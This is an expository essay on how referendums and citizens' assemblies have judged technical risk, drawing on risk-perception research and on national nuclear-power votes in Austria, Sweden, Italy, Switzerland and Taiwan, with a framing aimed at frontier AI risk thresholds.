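# How referendums and citizens' assemblies have judged technical risk, and what that means for frontier AI thresholds

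## What referendums and citizens' assemblies are, and how to test their judgement of risk

A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a specific question. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen at random, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. Since the 1970s governments have used both for decisions that involve technical risk, such as whether to run nuclear power stations, whether to allow genetic engineering and how far state surveillance may go. They might one day help to decide how much risk to accept from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. How well they would do this depends partly on how well lay people judge such risks, which is hard to measure because ballots don't record voters' estimates of probability.

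### Referendums

Referendums differ in who calls them and whether the result is binding. Under the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), which the constitutional lawyers of its Venice Commission drafted, a vote is mandatory if the constitution or a statute requires it, and optional if an authority, a minority in parliament or part of the electorate asks for it. The authorities must respect the result of a binding referendum, while after an advisory one they still make the decision but should at least recommend a course of action. A popular initiative puts a proposal to a vote if enough citizens sign for it, and in some countries parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot.

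In some referendums, people vote on the full text of a law, and a Yes majority enacts it. In others, they vote only on a principle, and drafting starts after a Yes majority. Voters who agree in principle to give up a technology may not yet know the dates, the exceptions or the cost.

A quorum is a minimum turnout, or a minimum share of the whole electorate voting in favour, that a referendum must reach for its result to count. The Venice Commission advises against both kinds, and it objects to turnout quorums partly because opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home. Suppose 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% don't intend to vote. If the quorum is half the electorate, the proposal passes if the opponents vote, because turnout reaches 53%, but fails if they abstain, because turnout is only 48%. When a vote fails on turnout, the result alone is therefore a poor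 guide to how many people opposed the proposal.

The Code also recommends that an impartial body check that the question is clear and does not hint at an answer, for instance by mentioning the supposed consequences of a Yes. It recommends that voters receive balanced material at least two weeks before polling day. The first version of the Code dates from 2006–07, long after Austrians and Swedes had voted on nuclear power.

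### Mini-publics

Of the many designs for mini-publics, four recur in decisions about technology. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compares these designs using cases that public authorities commissioned up to 2020.

| Design | Average size | Average days of meetings | Average time from first to last meeting | Result |
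|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | Individual opinions before and after |

The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference in 1987. Its lay members spend a preparatory weekend working out their questions, put them to a panel of experts, and write recommendations that they usually have to agree on. The citizens' jury, which Ned Crosby devised in the United States in 1971, goes through the same stages as a citizens' assembly (learning, discussion, recommendation) with fewer people and much less time. Assembly members vote on the final text, which often comes with a minority report. James Fishkin's deliberative poll, from 1988,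 produces no joint report. The organisers survey the participants, let them question experts and talk in moderated small groups, and survey them again. The repeated survey makes this format the easiest of the four to measure. These labels are used loosely, and many recent British bodies called citizens' assemblies were closer to juries.

Many organisers now select members by what practitioners call a civic lottery. They post invitations to a random part of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters, and then draw members at random from those who accept, in proportions that reflect the demographic make-up of society. The draw cannot correct for the absence of people who never answer the letter, who probably care less about public affairs than those who do.

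An independent group of researchers often prepares the evidence for an assembly, and the members can usually ask for more witnesses. Experts and briefing papers inform an assembly roughly as a campaign informs referendum voters, and whoever picks them has some influence over the result. An assembly can also come before a referendum, as in Ireland, where the government called a referendum on abortion after the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had made its recommendations. The OECD has counted 716 deliberative exercises by public authorities in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants.

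### Estimating a risk and accepting it

People use the word "risk" for two judgements. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Risk acceptability is a judgement of whether the benefits justify the risk. An estimate can be factually wrong. Acceptability depends on both the estimate and people's values, so an engineer at a plant and a farmer downwind of it could agree on every number and still vote on opposite sides.

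Calibration is how closely people's probability estimates match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 separate events and about 20 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 60 happen, the estimates were far too low. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, because things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. A national vote on a power station can't be used to measure calibration, because that takes many stated probabilities and many known outcomes, and the vote doesn't provide either.

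A simple model of the voter shows how much goes missing. Let *p* be the probability of a serious accident that the voter has in mind, *L* the loss it would bring to that voter, and *B* the benefit of having the plant. The voter opposes the plant when

*p* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose Anna and Boris both value the plant at €1,000 and would lose €20 million in an accident. Anna puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 100, which gives an expected loss of €200,000. Boris puts it at 1 in 10,000, which gives €2,000. Both vote No, though their estimates differ a hundredfold and at most one of them can be close to the truth. Clara also values the plant at €1,000, but she puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and would lose only €500,000. Her expected loss is €500, so she votes Yes, although she thinks an accident is ten times as likely as Boris does. Real voters do not do this calculation, and they vote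 on governments and parties as well as on reactors, so it is even harder to infer their risk estimates from their votes.

### Five indirect tests

Calibration can't be measured here, so the evidence has to be indirect: what people knew, whether their estimates agreed with those of experts, what happened later, whether irrelevant features of wording or timing changed their views, and whether those views lasted.

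Factual knowledge is the easiest to check. Mini-publics can use a quiz, and referendums can use a post-vote survey, which asks a representative sample how they voted, why, and what they knew. Voters who do not know what a proposal would do can hardly have weighed its risks, but someone can know every fact in the quiz and still misjudge a probability. Mini-publics tend to do well on tests of factual knowledge. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, from the British participation charity Involve, describes a Danish deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro. The poll raised participants' knowledge above that of the general public, including their knowledge of arguments they disagreed with, and the gain was still there three months later.

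Agreement with expert estimates is a good test where experts have plenty of data, as with road deaths. It is weaker where they rely on models of accidents that have rarely or never happened, since experts can all make the same mistake. The test applies only to estimates, because expertise in reactor physics gives nobody special standing on whether the risk is worth taking.

Later events usually don't settle whether a judgement of risk was right. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, and two people put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year. The chance of a decade without an accident is about 90% on the first estimate and 99.9% on the second, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. An accident would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, which makes it roughly 95 times more likely. The decision also changes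 what evidence is available, because a plant that voters block can never melt down, so nobody finds out whether they were right to fear it.

One way to test judgement is to check whether answers change with irrelevant features, such as the wording of the question. If the same people answer differently when the wording changes but the facts do not, at least one of their answers does not rest on a settled judgement. Consistent answers prove little, since a person can be wrong under every wording. A real referendum asks one question on one date, so the comparison has to come from survey experiments or repeated votes. Timing is especially hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. A vote just after a foreign reactor accident may reflect panic, but the accident is also evidence about reactors.

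Stability over time helps to separate considered views from passing ones, though people can also hold on to a mistaken view or sensibly change their minds in response to news. Fishkin found significant change on 72% of 58 measures of policy attitude across nine national deliberative polls, so opinions are often unsettled before deliberation. He argues that a view deserves more weight if it survives good information and opposing arguments, even when nobody has changed their mind. Involve cautions that pressure to conform can also shift opinion in a group.

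### Why lay people and experts rank hazards differently

The best-known comparison of lay and expert judgement of risk is *Rating the risks* (1979), by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. They asked four groups to rate 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional club), and fifteen professional risk assessors. Each participant gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. But the experts rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power as riskier than the lay groups did. The groups were small and none was a sample of the public,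 but the pattern has lasted. According to *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most radiation experts still see less risk than the public in nuclear power and nuclear waste, and more in medical X-rays and radon gas.

The experts and lay groups seem to have meant different things by "risk". The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, where 1 is a perfect match, while the lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62.

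Part of the gap came from beliefs about disasters. By the researchers' calculations, reported in *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American government assessment from the 1970s, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in any year with 100 reactors running were about two million to one. Prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which some respondents may have counted, but the difference is still very large.

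Disasters did not explain the risk ratings of the other hazards nearly as well, so the researchers had people rate all 30 on nine qualities, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of all nine. People's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, combined with their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill, predicted the risk ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Many of these qualities are correlated, and Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), groups them into two factors. Nuclear power is high on both "dread risk", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown risk", which covers those that seem new, invisible and slow to show their harm.

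Many readers have concluded that lay people count things that experts leave out, and there is much truth in this. Measuring risk in deaths per year is a choice about what to count. By that measure, a thousand deaths in one night are equal to a thousand spread over a year, and a risk that a climber chooses is equal to one that a utility imposes on its neighbours. Someone who weighs these differently is not making a factual mistake, so dread belongs in *L*, not *p*, in the voter's sum above.

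However, the argument does not apply to all of the data. An expectation of 100,000 deaths is an estimate and can be corrected like any other. A correlation between dread and perceived risk does not show which comes first, since people may dread a technology because they already believe it is dangerous. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) began from biases that experts as well as lay people show when they judge risks.

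### Framing

Framing is the effect on people's choices of how a question, its options or the information is presented. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the standard demonstration, in which students read about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, and under D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D. A and C are the same programme, but support for it fell from 72% to 22% when it was described by deaths instead of lives saved.

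The reversal also appeared among university faculty and physicians, so education does not remove it. However, "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so some students may have read 200 as a minimum. The choices were also hypothetical, whereas referendum voters hear both sides' wording over weeks.

In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman argue that people give small probabilities more weight than they should. If so, a voter who estimates the risk of a rare accident accurately could still act as if it were larger. They also argue that people value cutting a risk from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%, which would give a proposal to ban a technology an advantage over one that reduces the risk by the same amount without eliminating it.

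Rewording the same facts, as the disease problem does, is different from stressing different facts. "One chance in 10,000 of a serious accident" and "a 99.99% chance of none" give the same information, so a voter whose choice depends on which one they read has made some kind of mistake. But a leaflet about radioactive waste and a leaflet about coal smoke can both be accurate, and a voter persuaded by either may have learned something.

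The choice of options on a ballot can change the result even if no voter changes their mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters want to build new reactors, with keeping the existing ones as their second choice and closing them as their last. Another 35 have the reverse order, and the remaining 25 prefer keeping the reactors, then closing them. Closing beats building by 60 to 40 in a two-option vote, and keeping beats closing by 65 to 35. If all three options are on the ballot and the one with the most first choices wins, building wins with 40. The Council of Europe now advises that a ballot with several options should include the status quo and that no option should pass without an absolute majority, a rule that would stop building from winning with 40 votes. Sweden had no such guidance in 1980, when it put three options on nuclear power to its voters.

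## Austria 1978 and Sweden 1980: the first national votes on nuclear power

Austria held the first national referendum on nuclear power on 5 November 1978, and Sweden voted on 23 March 1980. Switzerland held votes between the two, and Italy and Taiwan voted later. Austrians answered one question about one finished reactor, while Swedes chose among three programmes. Neither result is easy to read as a judgement of risk, in Austria mostly because the chancellor tied his own future to the vote, and in Sweden because of how the options were worded.

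### Austria: one reactor and one chancellor

The Austrian government decided in 1971 to build a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube in Lower Austria, and work began the next year. According to Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, more than half of the region's population favoured the plant in the early 1970s and over 30% were indifferent. By 1976 protest had spread, and the government responded with public debates between experts in ten cities. Bayer thinks the government assumed that people opposed the technology because they knew too little about it. Opponents filled the halls. Christian Forstner's chapter on Austria in Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, quotes a file note on a Vienna meeting attended by about 1,000 people, 90% of them anti-nuclear. The campaign united scattered local groups in a national movement.

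Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a narrow majority and could have started the Zwentendorf plant alone, but they wanted the conservative People's Party to share the responsibility. In 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with the Social Democrats. His party still favoured nuclear power in principle but now held that the plant's safety problems remained unsolved. Bayer sees an electoral motive for the break, since the Swedish Social Democrats had lost power in 1976 partly over nuclear policy. Kreisky, who had until then rejected a referendum, called one in June, when polls showed about 60% in favour of starting the plant.

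Formally, Austrians voted on whether an act of 7 July 1978 on "the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Austria" should take effect. The act's title added in brackets that this meant starting the Zwentendorf plant. Alexander Tollmann, a geologist who led one of the No campaigns, objected that this combined two questions, because a voter could accept nuclear power and still reject this reactor on this site. A Yes would have started the plant, but the act did not provide for what would happen to it after a No.

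About two weeks before the vote, Kreisky raised a third question, whether he would stay in office. Accounts often say he promised to resign if he lost, but Bayer quotes a vaguer statement: "I don't want to say that I definitely won't resign." Kreisky added that a No would be a defeat for the party. His career had no bearing on whether the reactor was safe, so a voter who took it into account was no longer voting only on risk. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, concludes that the campaign indirectly became a confrontation between government and opposition.

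The No side won by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47%. Turnout was 64.1%, compared with more than 90% at general elections in those years. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched from No to Yes. Officials also counted almost 76,000 invalid papers. With a margin this small, almost any influence on the vote could have decided the result.

It is less clear which way Kreisky's remark pushed the result. Forstner thinks some conservatives who supported nuclear power probably voted No to get rid of him. A 1979 voter analysis by a research society chaired by a senior SPÖ official found that about 13% of SPÖ supporters had voted No and only about 9% of People's Party supporters had backed the plant. It concluded that the result would have been much the same without the party pressure, because the conservatives who liked nuclear power but voted No were offset by the Social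 Democrats who disliked it but stayed at home.

The Salzburg anti-nuclear group PLAGE gives more weight to the second effect. Its *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* reports a summer 1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote again were in favour, because opponents were likelier to stay at home. According to the pollsters, most of these absent opponents were SPÖ supporters who did not want to defy their party. If the same was true in 1978, the chancellor's remark helped the Yes side. But the survey cannot show what people thought in 1978, because it came after a serious reactor accident in the United States, and Bayer describes opinion as moving clearly towards opening the plant in the years after the vote. Kreisky stayed on and won the SPÖ's best post-war result six months later, which suggests that few No voters badly wanted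 him gone.

Party loyalty was weak in Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, where 84.4% voted No. The Yes share of 15.6% was less than half the 35.6% that the SPÖ had won there in 1975. People there had marched for years against a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, and the main local newspaper had campaigned against nuclear power throughout the decade. In Vienna the districts split much as they did at elections. In working-class Simmering 67.6% voted Yes, while in the bourgeois Inner City 72% voted No. Vorarlberg's vote looks most like a settled opinion about nuclear power, though it followed years of one-sided coverage.

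### What became of Zwentendorf

A month after the vote, parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to produce energy. Both large parties accepted that only another referendum could reverse this, and some of their leaders hoped for one. Trade unions led a petition in 1980 to open the plant, and in March 1985 Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried and failed to get a second vote. The owners then wound up the company. NPP Zwentendorf, the plant's own website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. The reactor never ran, but it supplied spare parts to German plants of the same type, and engineers trained in it. The plant is now a venue for events, according to SRF's *Kernkraft in Österreich*.

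The Chernobyl disaster ended the argument in 1986, and the ban entered the constitution in 1999. Bayer therefore doubts the common belief that Austrians settled the matter in 1978. He thinks the parties created the anti-nuclear consensus, mostly after Chernobyl, and then attributed it to the referendum.

The ban still has broad support among the parties. When Norbert Hofer, a former leading politician of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), proposed loosening it in December 2026, the FPÖ (2026) called this his private opinion and ruled out a change. The SPÖ (2026), whose chancellor had once staked his standing on the reactor, accused Hofer of serving the interests of the nuclear lobby.

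### Sweden: from Three Mile Island to three options

In early 1979 Sweden had six reactors running and six more complete or under construction. Activists began a petition for a referendum that March. The Social Democrats, Conservatives and Liberals, who all supported nuclear power, replied that the issue was too technically complicated for a popular vote. On 28 March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A week later the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, backed a referendum, and the other two parties followed.

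Sweden had a general election due in September 1979, and Arne Kaijser explains in his chapter in Kirchhof's volume that a referendum let these parties keep the accident out of the campaign. The accident led to the vote, but politicians scheduled it almost a year later, which gave the first alarm time to fade, and nobody can say how Swedes would have voted in April 1979.

The activists expected a choice between closing the reactors and building more. But the Social Democrats did not want to share an option with the Conservatives, so in December the parties agreed on three options. *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report by Sweden's statistical office, Statistiska centralbyrån, gives the full text of each.

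Option 1 and the front of the option 2 ballot had the same text. Under both options, Sweden would phase out nuclear power at a rate that took account of the need for electricity "to maintain employment and prosperity". Until renewable sources became available, it would use at most twelve reactors, those in operation, ready to start or under construction. It would build no more, and safety would decide the order in which reactors closed, but neither option gave a date for the phase-out.

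The back of the option 2 ballot also promised energy conservation, protection for the most disadvantaged, more research on renewable energy, and a safety study and local safety committee for every nuclear plant. It opposed direct electric heating in new permanent housing. Most controversially, the state and the municipalities would own nuclear plants and other important future power stations, and taxes would take hydropower's excess profits. Voters who wanted twelve reactors under private ownership had to choose option 1, so the two options differed more over who should own power stations than over the risk of an accident.

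Option 3 began with a No to further expansion. The six working reactors would run under stricter safety rules and close within ten years, and the other reactors would never start. Sweden would also ban uranium mining and the reprocessing of spent fuel, and stop exporting reactors.

| | Main backers | Reactors allowed | Phase-out | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Conservatives | 12 | No date | 904,968 | 18.9% |
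| Option 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | 12 | No date | 1,869,344 | 39.1% |
| Option 3 | Centre Party, Communists, anti-nuclear movement | 6 | Within ten years | 1,846,911 | 38.7% |
| Blank | | | | 157,103 | 3.3% |

### One result, several majorities

Turnout was 75.6%, and no option won a majority. To find one, someone has to add options together, and the answer depends on which.

Options 1 and 2, which both meant doubling the number of working reactors from six to twelve, together took 58%. Supporters of nuclear power had therefore comfortably won the decision Sweden faced that spring, which was whether to load fuel into the waiting reactors. But all three options promised an end to nuclear power and no thirteenth reactor, and together they took 96.7%. A politician could equally leave out option 1, whose campaigners hardly mentioned the phase-out, and still claim 77.8% for the two campaigns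 that did talk about it.

The anti-nuclear side complained about the three options, with some reason, because option 2, whose slogan was "phasing out, but sensibly", could pass for a compromise. But in terms of votes, splitting support for twelve reactors between two options was risky for the supporters of nuclear power. Option 2 beat option 3 by only 22,433 votes. If about 11,200 people had switched from option 2 to option 3, option 3 would have come first and its supporters would have claimed victory, although 58% had voted for twelve reactors. Under the absolute-majority rule that the Council of Europe now recommends, none of the three would have passed.

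A straight choice between six reactors and twelve might have gone the other way. Leaving out the blank votes, option 3 would have needed about 464,000 people, a quarter of those who chose option 2, to switch to it. That seems a lot, but it is not absurd, because some of them presumably took the promised phase-out seriously and might have preferred early closure to an option that did not mention a phase-out.

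### Party loyalty and fear of accidents

The campaigns each had 18 million kronor of public money and stressed different risks. Option 3's supporters talked about accidents, waste and nuclear weapons, while their opponents talked about jobs and imported oil. In its leaflet, the campaign for option 2 promised to use nuclear power for another 20 to 25 years and warned that shutting it down quickly would threaten jobs (Linje 2, 1980).

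Political scientists at the University of Gothenburg designed their *Referendum study 1980* to explain how people voted. They questioned voters by telephone in January and February, interviewed them again in the weeks before polling day, and sent a postal survey afterwards. Asking the same people several times matters because researchers cannot tell from a single survey after the vote whether people chose an option because they feared reactors or adopted their party's arguments after choosing. Sören Holmberg and Kent Asp's *Kampen om kärnkraften* (1984) is the main book on the study.

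Party loyalty clearly counted, but a rough check of the vote totals shows that it does not explain why option 3 did so well. At the election six months earlier, the Centre Party, the Communists and the small Christian Democratic party, which also backed option 3, had won roughly 1.4 million votes. Option 3 won 1.85 million on a much lower turnout. Even if everyone who had voted for those parties also voted for option 3, it drew more than 400,000 other voters, many of whom must have come from parties that told them to vote differently. Option 1, by contrast, got about the same share as the Conservatives had at the election.

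Living near a reactor does not explain it either. Malmöhus county, home of the Barsebäck plant, gave option 3 its lowest share in the country, 24.9%. In the three other counties with nuclear plants, option 3 did better than its national average. County totals are weak evidence of how individuals voted, but they do not suggest that people simply feared a nearby plant.

### The date that parliament added

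Swedish referendums are only advisory, and parliament had to interpret this one. In June 1980 it resolved to close every reactor by 2010, a date that was not on any of the ballots. Parliament assumed that the last two reactors would start in 1985 and run for 25 years. Meanwhile, the expansion went ahead. The government approved fuel for the four waiting reactors within weeks. By 1985 Sweden produced three times as much nuclear power as at the time of the vote, and more per head than any other country.

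After Chernobyl the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, won parliament's approval to close the first reactor in the mid-1990s and called the decision "irreversible". Industry and the trade unions fought it, and in 1991 three parties postponed the closures indefinitely. A later agreement led to the closure of Barsebäck's two reactors in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, when nuclear power was supposed to end, ten reactors were still running, and after upgrades they could generate more electricity than twelve had in 1985. Parliament voted that year to allow replacements at existing sites. In 2015 the owners of four ageing reactors decided to shut them by 2020 for economic reasons.

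That left six reactors, the same number as in March 1980. In January 2024 Sweden lifted its legal limit of ten reactors and began allowing new ones outside existing sites, and since August 2025 the state has offered loans to companies that build them. Public opinion had also shifted, and in 2022 and 2023 most Swedes told pollsters that they wanted new reactors.

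## Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan: countries that voted on nuclear power more than once

Austria and Sweden each voted on nuclear power once, so their results cannot show whether or why opinion later changed. Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan have voted on it repeatedly. The table gives Yes votes as a share of valid votes. A Yes vote opposed or restricted nuclear power in Italy and Switzerland, but supported it in Taiwan.

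| Date | Question | Result | Turnout | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | | | | |
| Nov 1987 | Repeal three provisions, on siting, payments to host towns and projects abroad | Passed: 80.6%, 79.7% and 71.9% Yes | 65% | Chernobyl, April 1986 |
| June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants | Passed: 94% Yes | 55% | Fukushima, March 2011 |
| **Switzerland** | | | | |
| Feb 1979 | Give nearby voters a veto over new plants | Failed: 48.8% Yes | 50% | Protests at Kaiseraugst since 1975 |
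| May 1979 | Stricter licensing law | Passed: 68.9% Yes | 38% | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
| Sept 1984 | Build no more plants | Failed: 45.0% Yes | 42% | No recent accident |
| Sept 1990 | Give up nuclear power | Failed: 47.1% Yes | 40% | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Sept 1990 | Build no plants for ten years | Passed: 54.5% Yes | 40% | Same ballot |
| May 2003 | Give up nuclear power | Failed: 33.7% Yes | 50% | No recent accident |
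| May 2003 | Extend the moratorium | Failed: 41.6% Yes | 50% | Same ballot |
| Nov 2016 | Close every reactor after 45 years | Failed: 45.8% Yes | 45% | Fukushima, 2011 |
| May 2017 | Energy law with a ban on new plants | Passed: 58.2% Yes | 43% | The failed vote six months earlier |
| **Taiwan** | | | | |
| Nov 2018 | Repeal the 2025 closing date for all plants | Passed: 59.5% Yes | 55% | Large blackout, August 2017; local elections the same day |
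| Dec 2021 | Open the unfinished fourth plant | Failed: 47.2% Yes | 41% | COVID-19 had delayed the vote |
| Aug 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if the regulator finds it safe | Failed despite 74.2% Yes | 30% | Last reactor closed in May |
| Nov 2026 | Abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | Passed: 62.0% Yes | 63% | Local elections the same day |

No country has asked voters exactly the same question twice, so a change in the result can come from the wording, from events or from the electorate. Switzerland comes closest to a repeated test.

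### Italy: three narrow questions after Chernobyl

Italian citizens can use a referendum only to repeal a law or part of one, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. In 1987, opponents of nuclear power therefore could not ask whether Italy should give it up. Instead, they chose three existing provisions whose repeal would hinder new plants. The first let a committee of ministers choose the site of a power station if the local authorities failed to agree on one in time. The second paid money to municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal-fired plants. The third allowed ENEL, the state electricity company, to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Repealing all three would not have closed any reactors. Someone could also favour nuclear power and still think that local authorities should decide where to build.

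About 80% voted to repeal the siting rule and the payments, but only 72% voted to stop ENEL from working abroad, so some voters evidently judged each question separately. They may have objected more to reactors near their homes than to reactors in general.

The vote came eighteen months after the Chernobyl disaster. The campaign was about whether Italy should have nuclear power at all, and politicians read the result the same way. The government stopped work on a large plant at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and Italy closed its last two operating plants in 1990. According to *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026), from World Nuclear News, the news service of the nuclear industry's world association, Italians decided in that referendum to phase out nuclear power. The ballot papers did not ask whether to phase it out, although most people who voted Yes probably wanted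 to.

Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed legislation to bring nuclear power back. In 2010, opponents of the legislation collected signatures for a vote to repeal it, and Italian law requires such votes to be held between mid-April and mid-June. The accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011 put nuclear safety in the news three months before the vote but did not cause it.

After Three Mile Island, Sweden's parties promised a referendum and scheduled it for a year later, whereas Berlusconi tried to avoid one altogether. In late March his government announced a moratorium of at least a year. Parliament then repealed parts of the nuclear legislation, because a referendum lapses if nothing is left to repeal. Berlusconi said openly that he wanted to let public opinion calm down and that Italy would need nuclear power later. *Italy votes no to nuclear power* (Physics Today, 2011) reports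 that the Court of Cassation ruled that the vote should go ahead anyway.

The referendum was far from certain to reach the quorum. Every Italian referendum on repealing a law since 1995 had failed for lack of turnout, and the government had refused to hold this one together with the local elections in May, which would have brought more people to the polls. Physics Today reported an estimated turnout of 57%. The final figure, including Italians abroad, was about 55%, roughly five points above the quorum.

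The 94% for Yes is a poor measure of opinion, because supporters of nuclear power had a good reason to stay at home. A more useful figure is the share of the whole electorate that voted Yes, which was about half and shows that opposition was very broad. Other issues may have raised even this figure. Voters received four ballot papers, including two on water services and one on a law that let ministers postpone their own criminal trials. Turnout was almost the same for all four, so nobody can tell how many people came because of Fukushima.

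Parliament has since changed course without asking the voters again. The Chamber of Deputies passed a bill on "sustainable" nuclear power in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate passed it on 23 September by 81 to 51. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law does not authorise any plant or specify where one could be built. It gives the government twelve months to write decrees on construction, operation, waste and dismantling. Opponents could in principle try to repeal those decrees in another referendum once they are issued.

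### Switzerland: no to an exit, yes to a pause

Swiss citizens vote up to four times a year on national questions, which have included gene technology and state surveillance. A popular initiative to amend the constitution needs 100,000 signatures and then a majority of both the voters and the cantons, the country's 26 member states. Citizens can also challenge a law that parliament has passed by collecting 50,000 signatures, and a majority of the voters then decides. Neither kind of vote requires a minimum turnout.

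Switzerland first voted on nuclear power on 18 February 1979, after years of protest against a plant planned at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. The initiative would have required the consent of voters in the surrounding communes and cantons before a plant could get a licence. It won 48.8% of the vote, 38 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. It would have won a popular majority if fewer than 2% of voters had changed sides, though it also needed a majority of the cantons. In May, 68.9% approved a stricter licensing law, which required companies to prove that the country needed a new plant. The difference between the two results doesn't measure the accident's effect, because the law was much milder than the initiative and had the government's support.

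Swiss voters decided on two nuclear initiatives on 23 September 1990. One would have made Switzerland give up nuclear power, and 47.1% supported it. The other proposed a ten-year halt to new plants, and 54.5% supported it. At least 7% of voters must therefore have said Yes to the halt and No to the exit. This is better evidence than two separate votes could give, since turnout, the news and the state of the economy were the same for both questions. These voters distinguished between building new reactors and closing old ones, which is reasonable because a new plant adds a risk, while closing an old one means replacing the electricity it supplies. The halt also required giving up little, since the Kaiseraugst project had collapsed in 1988 and no company was about to start another.

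Swiss voters faced a similar pair of questions in 2003, seventeen years after Chernobyl. Support for an exit from nuclear power had dropped from 47.1% in 1990 to 33.7%, and support for a moratorium from 54.5% to 41.6%. The new texts differed in detail from those of 1990, but a fall of about thirteen points on both questions looks more like a general change in mood than a reaction to particular clauses. In 2016, five years after Fukushima, 45.8% voted for an exit, close to the 1990 level.

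I think the most natural reading of the three votes is that support for an exit rises after an accident and fades as people forget. But three votes are very few, and the 1984 result fits less neatly, because 45.0% voted against any further plants that year, before Chernobyl and more than five years after Three Mile Island. Even if support does rise after an accident, we can't tell from the votes whether people gave the accident too much weight.

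### How Swiss voters rejected one phase-out and accepted another

Two months after Fukushima, the Swiss government and parliament decided to leave nuclear power gradually. The Greens wanted fixed dates, and their initiative, voted on 27 November 2016, would have limited each reactor to 45 years of operation. Three of the country's five reactors would have had to close in 2017, and the other two in 2024 and 2029. The government also wanted to leave nuclear power but opposed the initiative, warning that Switzerland would have to import electricity, some of it from coal, and that the plants' owners would demand compensation. The initiative failed, with 54.2% against.

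The energy law of 21 May 2017 banned new plants, raised support for renewable energy and let the existing reactors run for as long as they were safe, with no closing dates. The right-wing Swiss People's Party forced a vote on the law, and 58.2% of voters approved it.

These results can be explained without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose that the same people voted both times and cared only about nuclear power. The 46% who wanted fixed dates would also have accepted the weaker law, while about 42% would have rejected both proposals. The remaining 12% wanted to leave nuclear power, but without a timetable, so they were on the winning side both times. The official VOTO survey after the November 2016 vote supports this account. It found that many more voters wanted an eventual exit than had voted for the initiative, and that the pace had put off many who voted No.

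The two electorates were not identical, and voters had more than reactors to consider. The law won about 220,000 more votes than the initiative had, though turnout was lower. Much of the 2017 campaign was about money. The People's Party told families that the energy strategy would cost them 3,200 francs a year, while the government estimated that it would add about 40 francs to an average household's electricity bill. The figures covered different things, and the eightyfold gap between them gave voters little help in judging the costs. Some Yes voters may have wanted solar subsidies and cared little about reactors.

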